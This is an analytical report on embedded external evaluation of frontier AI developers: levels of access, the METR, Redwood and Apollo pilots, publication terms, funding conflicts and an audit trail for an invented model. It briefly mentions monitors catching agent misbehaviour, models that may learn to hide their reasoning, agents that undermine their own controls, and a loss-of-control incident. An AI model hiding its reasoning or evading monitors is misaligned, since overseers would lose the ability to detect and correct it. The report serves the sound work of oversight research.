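*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which reported how little time outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, treats access to the model, information about it and testing time separately. It defines three levels of access and information, from sending prompts with minimal information to inspecting the model's internals with comprehensive documentation. A tester who has the model's weights for three days may learn less than one who has good API access for two months.

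Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. If the model does something dangerous, the tester has proved that customers can get it to do so. If it doesn't, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, the model refused or a filter blocked it, and can't be sure that the company hasn't changed the model since the previous day.

If testers use a version of the model without safeguards, refusals and filters can't explain a low score. Testers still need to know how this version differs from the one on sale, and may need to train it further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment of GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. ARC concluded that it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to make a reliable judgement.

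Internal model data includes the model's written reasoning, copies saved during training (checkpoints) and records of the training itself. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught 80% of bad behaviour on average, while monitors that could not caught 52%. Checkpoints can show a tendency that rises during training but is no longer visible at release, and testers can use training records to find the cause. Anthropic, for example, reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. A tester with only the finished model would have been unlikely to find the error.

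An evaluator with access to staff, logs and live systems can see how the company actually uses and monitors its models. METR called one weakness in Anthropic's monitoring "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Employees can also describe undocumented practices, and the evaluator can compare their accounts with the logs.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how confident an audit's conclusions can be. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule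 out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Auditors today must therefore assume that the developer is not making a determined effort to deceive them.

### The first embedded assessments

Embedded assessments usually take place in the developer's offices. Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and federal examiners have a permanent presence at the largest banks.

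Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on site can protect a company's secrets better than remote testing. The developer can supply the laptops, escort the visitors and check what leaves the building, whereas remote testing exposes login details over the internet. Evaluators on site can also follow up an unexpected finding the same day, and they already know the systems if an incident happens.

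In the first pilot, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. The published account describes no test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, including whether the right person saw it in time. It also mentions no formal way to escalate a finding if Anthropic had declined to fix a problem, though Anthropic did act quickly on some of the serious problems.

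In the second pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 in API credits. The terms also let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the published report, except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms.

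One researcher each from METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The evaluators had also agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI redacted, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

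A very small team with internal access can therefore find faults the developer missed, but none of these teams saw enough of the company to confirm that the rest of it was sound.

### Duration, terms, publication and escalation

A fixed-length assessment is the easiest to plan, but it may end just as the evaluators find something important. A flexible one continues until they have answered an agreed set of questions, so it needs a clear stopping rule. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a periodic report is soon out of date. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Unannounced visits would make it harder for the developer to stage a good impression, but it would still have to arrange security at short notice.

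Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the staff they assess. Rotating them reduces that risk but loses the knowledge they have built up. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer should periodically review the findings, which seems a better compromise while qualified people are scarce.

They would have both sides agree on the terms before work starts. Evaluators should have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the developer should give a reason for refusing any further request. The agreement should protect evaluators from legal action over tests within its scope, and require them to wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Similarly, some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

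Publication is harder to settle because evaluators may find things that embarrass the company or help someone suing it. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI has reason to worry now because California sued it in November over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state's attorney general called a wider loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny can be worse off than one that refuses, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

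Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could correct errors and remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they look bad. The evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. An exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw before publication, might attract more participants, but the public would then mostly see the assessments that went well.

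Someone also has to act on the findings. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be responsible for the response and unresolved concerns to go to the board or a similar body. For now, they would keep referral to a government agency as a later step for particularly serious cases. That order suits a voluntary scheme, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success. An evaluator who believes that people outside the company are in immediate danger should be able to contact an official from the start.

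### What followed the September pledges

Dario Amodei pledged in September to give an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR had begun by 15 October 2026, when the company published *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of the internal risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question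 in public without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A reader needs to know an evaluator's tier before relying on its report, because "independent evaluator" covers very different arrangements at the same company.

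OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has the most clearly described task. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

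These assessors' access depends on what each task needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that they get less access than an employee has. That criticism seems right, because OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and METR's first assessment covers one training run, so it could miss a problem in another. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and could still meet the pledge later.

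Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against office gossip, but it also weakens one of the main reasons for being on site, hearing about problems nobody recorded. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

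Before granting these rights, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic reportedly became more open during the negotiations. The companies still choose their evaluators.

### Government laboratories, private verifiers and non-profits

| | Government laboratory, such as AISI | Licensed private verifier | Non-profit evaluator, such as METR |
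|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Needs no income from developers, but needs their cooperation where testing is voluntary; ministers can interfere | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Depends on donors and on invitations from developers |
| Expertise | Strong on security threats, with access to intelligence | Strong on checking records; less experience with frontier models | Strong on model behaviour, in a few specialities |
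| Secrecy | Can handle classified information, but may publish less | Bound by its contract and licence | Inclined to publish, within negotiated limits; usually can't see classified material |
| Capacity | Limited by budgets and public-sector pay | Could grow quickly if the law creates demand | Small; a team at one developer can't work at another |

Government laboratories are weakened by political control, as the reported stop-work order at CAISI showed. They also make mistakes, as AISI did in July when agents in its evaluation acted against real targets.

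Non-profits have produced most of the published evidence about what happens inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. The four companies also answered a detailed questionnaire, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR could publish without the companies' approval.

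The main obstacle to placing a permanent team at every frontier laboratory is finding enough specialists. Teams of six at five laboratories would take 30 people, nearly as many as the EU's AI Office has working on AI safety. Private firms could supply more, especially for compliance audits, which depend less on rare knowledge of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting such firms and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. This body would resemble the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

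### Who pays

METR has said that it relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It does accept some help in kind, including computing credits and non-public access, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The credits matter because a single investigation can use $400,000 worth.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, and that pooled or government funding would be better but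 doesn't exist yet. Accenture would probably not qualify as independent under the minimum standard that Charnock and colleagues endorse, which rules out significant commercial ties.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar question. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

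The best evidence on whether such ties distort audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent engineers repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

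Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference held among auditors who worked under both systems, so it came from the incentives and not just from a better choice of auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

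The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. This matters for AI because even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on the developer for access, and may not be invited back if it offends the company. Central payment would not change that, but having a regulator assign the evaluators would. With so few qualified teams, a pure lottery might send biologists to test hacking skills, so the regulator would have to draw from those with the right expertise.

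Repeat checks should transfer well to test results, because someone else can run the test again. They would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. An evaluator that publishes four reports a year, each with a one-in-five chance of a check, has a 59% chance of facing at least one. Judgements about a company's culture or monitoring are harder to check, since there is no measurement, like a pollution reading, to compare them with. An evaluator that wants to please a developer can also do so without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrow scope and reporting accurately on the part that works.

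The scale of false reporting in Gujarat is weak evidence of its scale in AI, where nobody has run a similar experiment. METR has repeatedly published findings that must have been unwelcome to the developers that hosted it. But a paid market for AI audits is about to emerge, and the Gujarat result is a good reason to set up central payment, official assignment and repeat checks before auditors come to depend on developers' fees.

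### An audit trail for one threshold decision

The decision to release Kestrel, the invented model from earlier, shows what an auditor would need. Kestrel's score of 22 out of 40 was above the threshold for extra safeguards but below 28, the threshold that rules out general release. All figures are illustrative.

| Question | Records | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applied? | The framework in force and its dated earlier versions | Confirm that nobody moved a threshold after seeing the results |
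| Which model did the testers use? | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights; a record of how the developer removed refusals | Give both versions the same harmless tasks and compare their ability |
| Did the test draw out its best performance? | Time limits, tools, prompts and token budgets | Compare them with a realistic attacker's resources; rerun some failed exercises with more |
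| Are all the runs there? | The results file, plus job logs and computing bills from a separate system | Look for runs that used computing time but have no recorded result |
| Is the score right? | Full transcripts and the scoring program | Rescore a random sample by hand and look for shortcuts |
| Do the safeguards work? | Red-team logs, repairs and the live filter settings | Repeat the old attacks on the product that customers use |
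| Who decided, and on what grounds? | The dated decision, the evidence attached and any objections | Interview the testers and the decision-maker separately |
| Has anything changed since? | Monitoring alerts, incident reports and newly connected tools | Check whether any change should have led to a retest |

An auditor with access only to the public interface could do little more than repeat the old attacks. Most of the other checks require internal records, and the interviews require staff who can speak freely.

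The auditor doesn't have to repeat everything. Kestrel failed 18 exercises, each with a one-hour limit. Suppose it could complete 7 of those 18 reliably if it had ten hours. If the auditor picks 6 of the 18 at random and reruns them with the longer limit, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (11/18 × 10/17 × 9/16 × 8/15 × 7/14 × 6/13) ≈ 0.975

One success would not put Kestrel over the threshold of 28, but it would show that the time limit had hidden some of its ability. The auditor would then rerun the other failed exercises and get a total of 29.

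The report should state these findings separately. The original score of 22 can be reproduced under the same conditions. If the framework set no minimum time limit, the developer followed it as written. But the evidence did not show that Kestrel was below the threshold for general release, so the release was a mistake, even though it would have passed a narrow compliance audit.

The auditor should also state which model version, tools and filters the findings cover. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A favourable finding about Kestrel would have lapsed when customers connected it to the new scanning tool.
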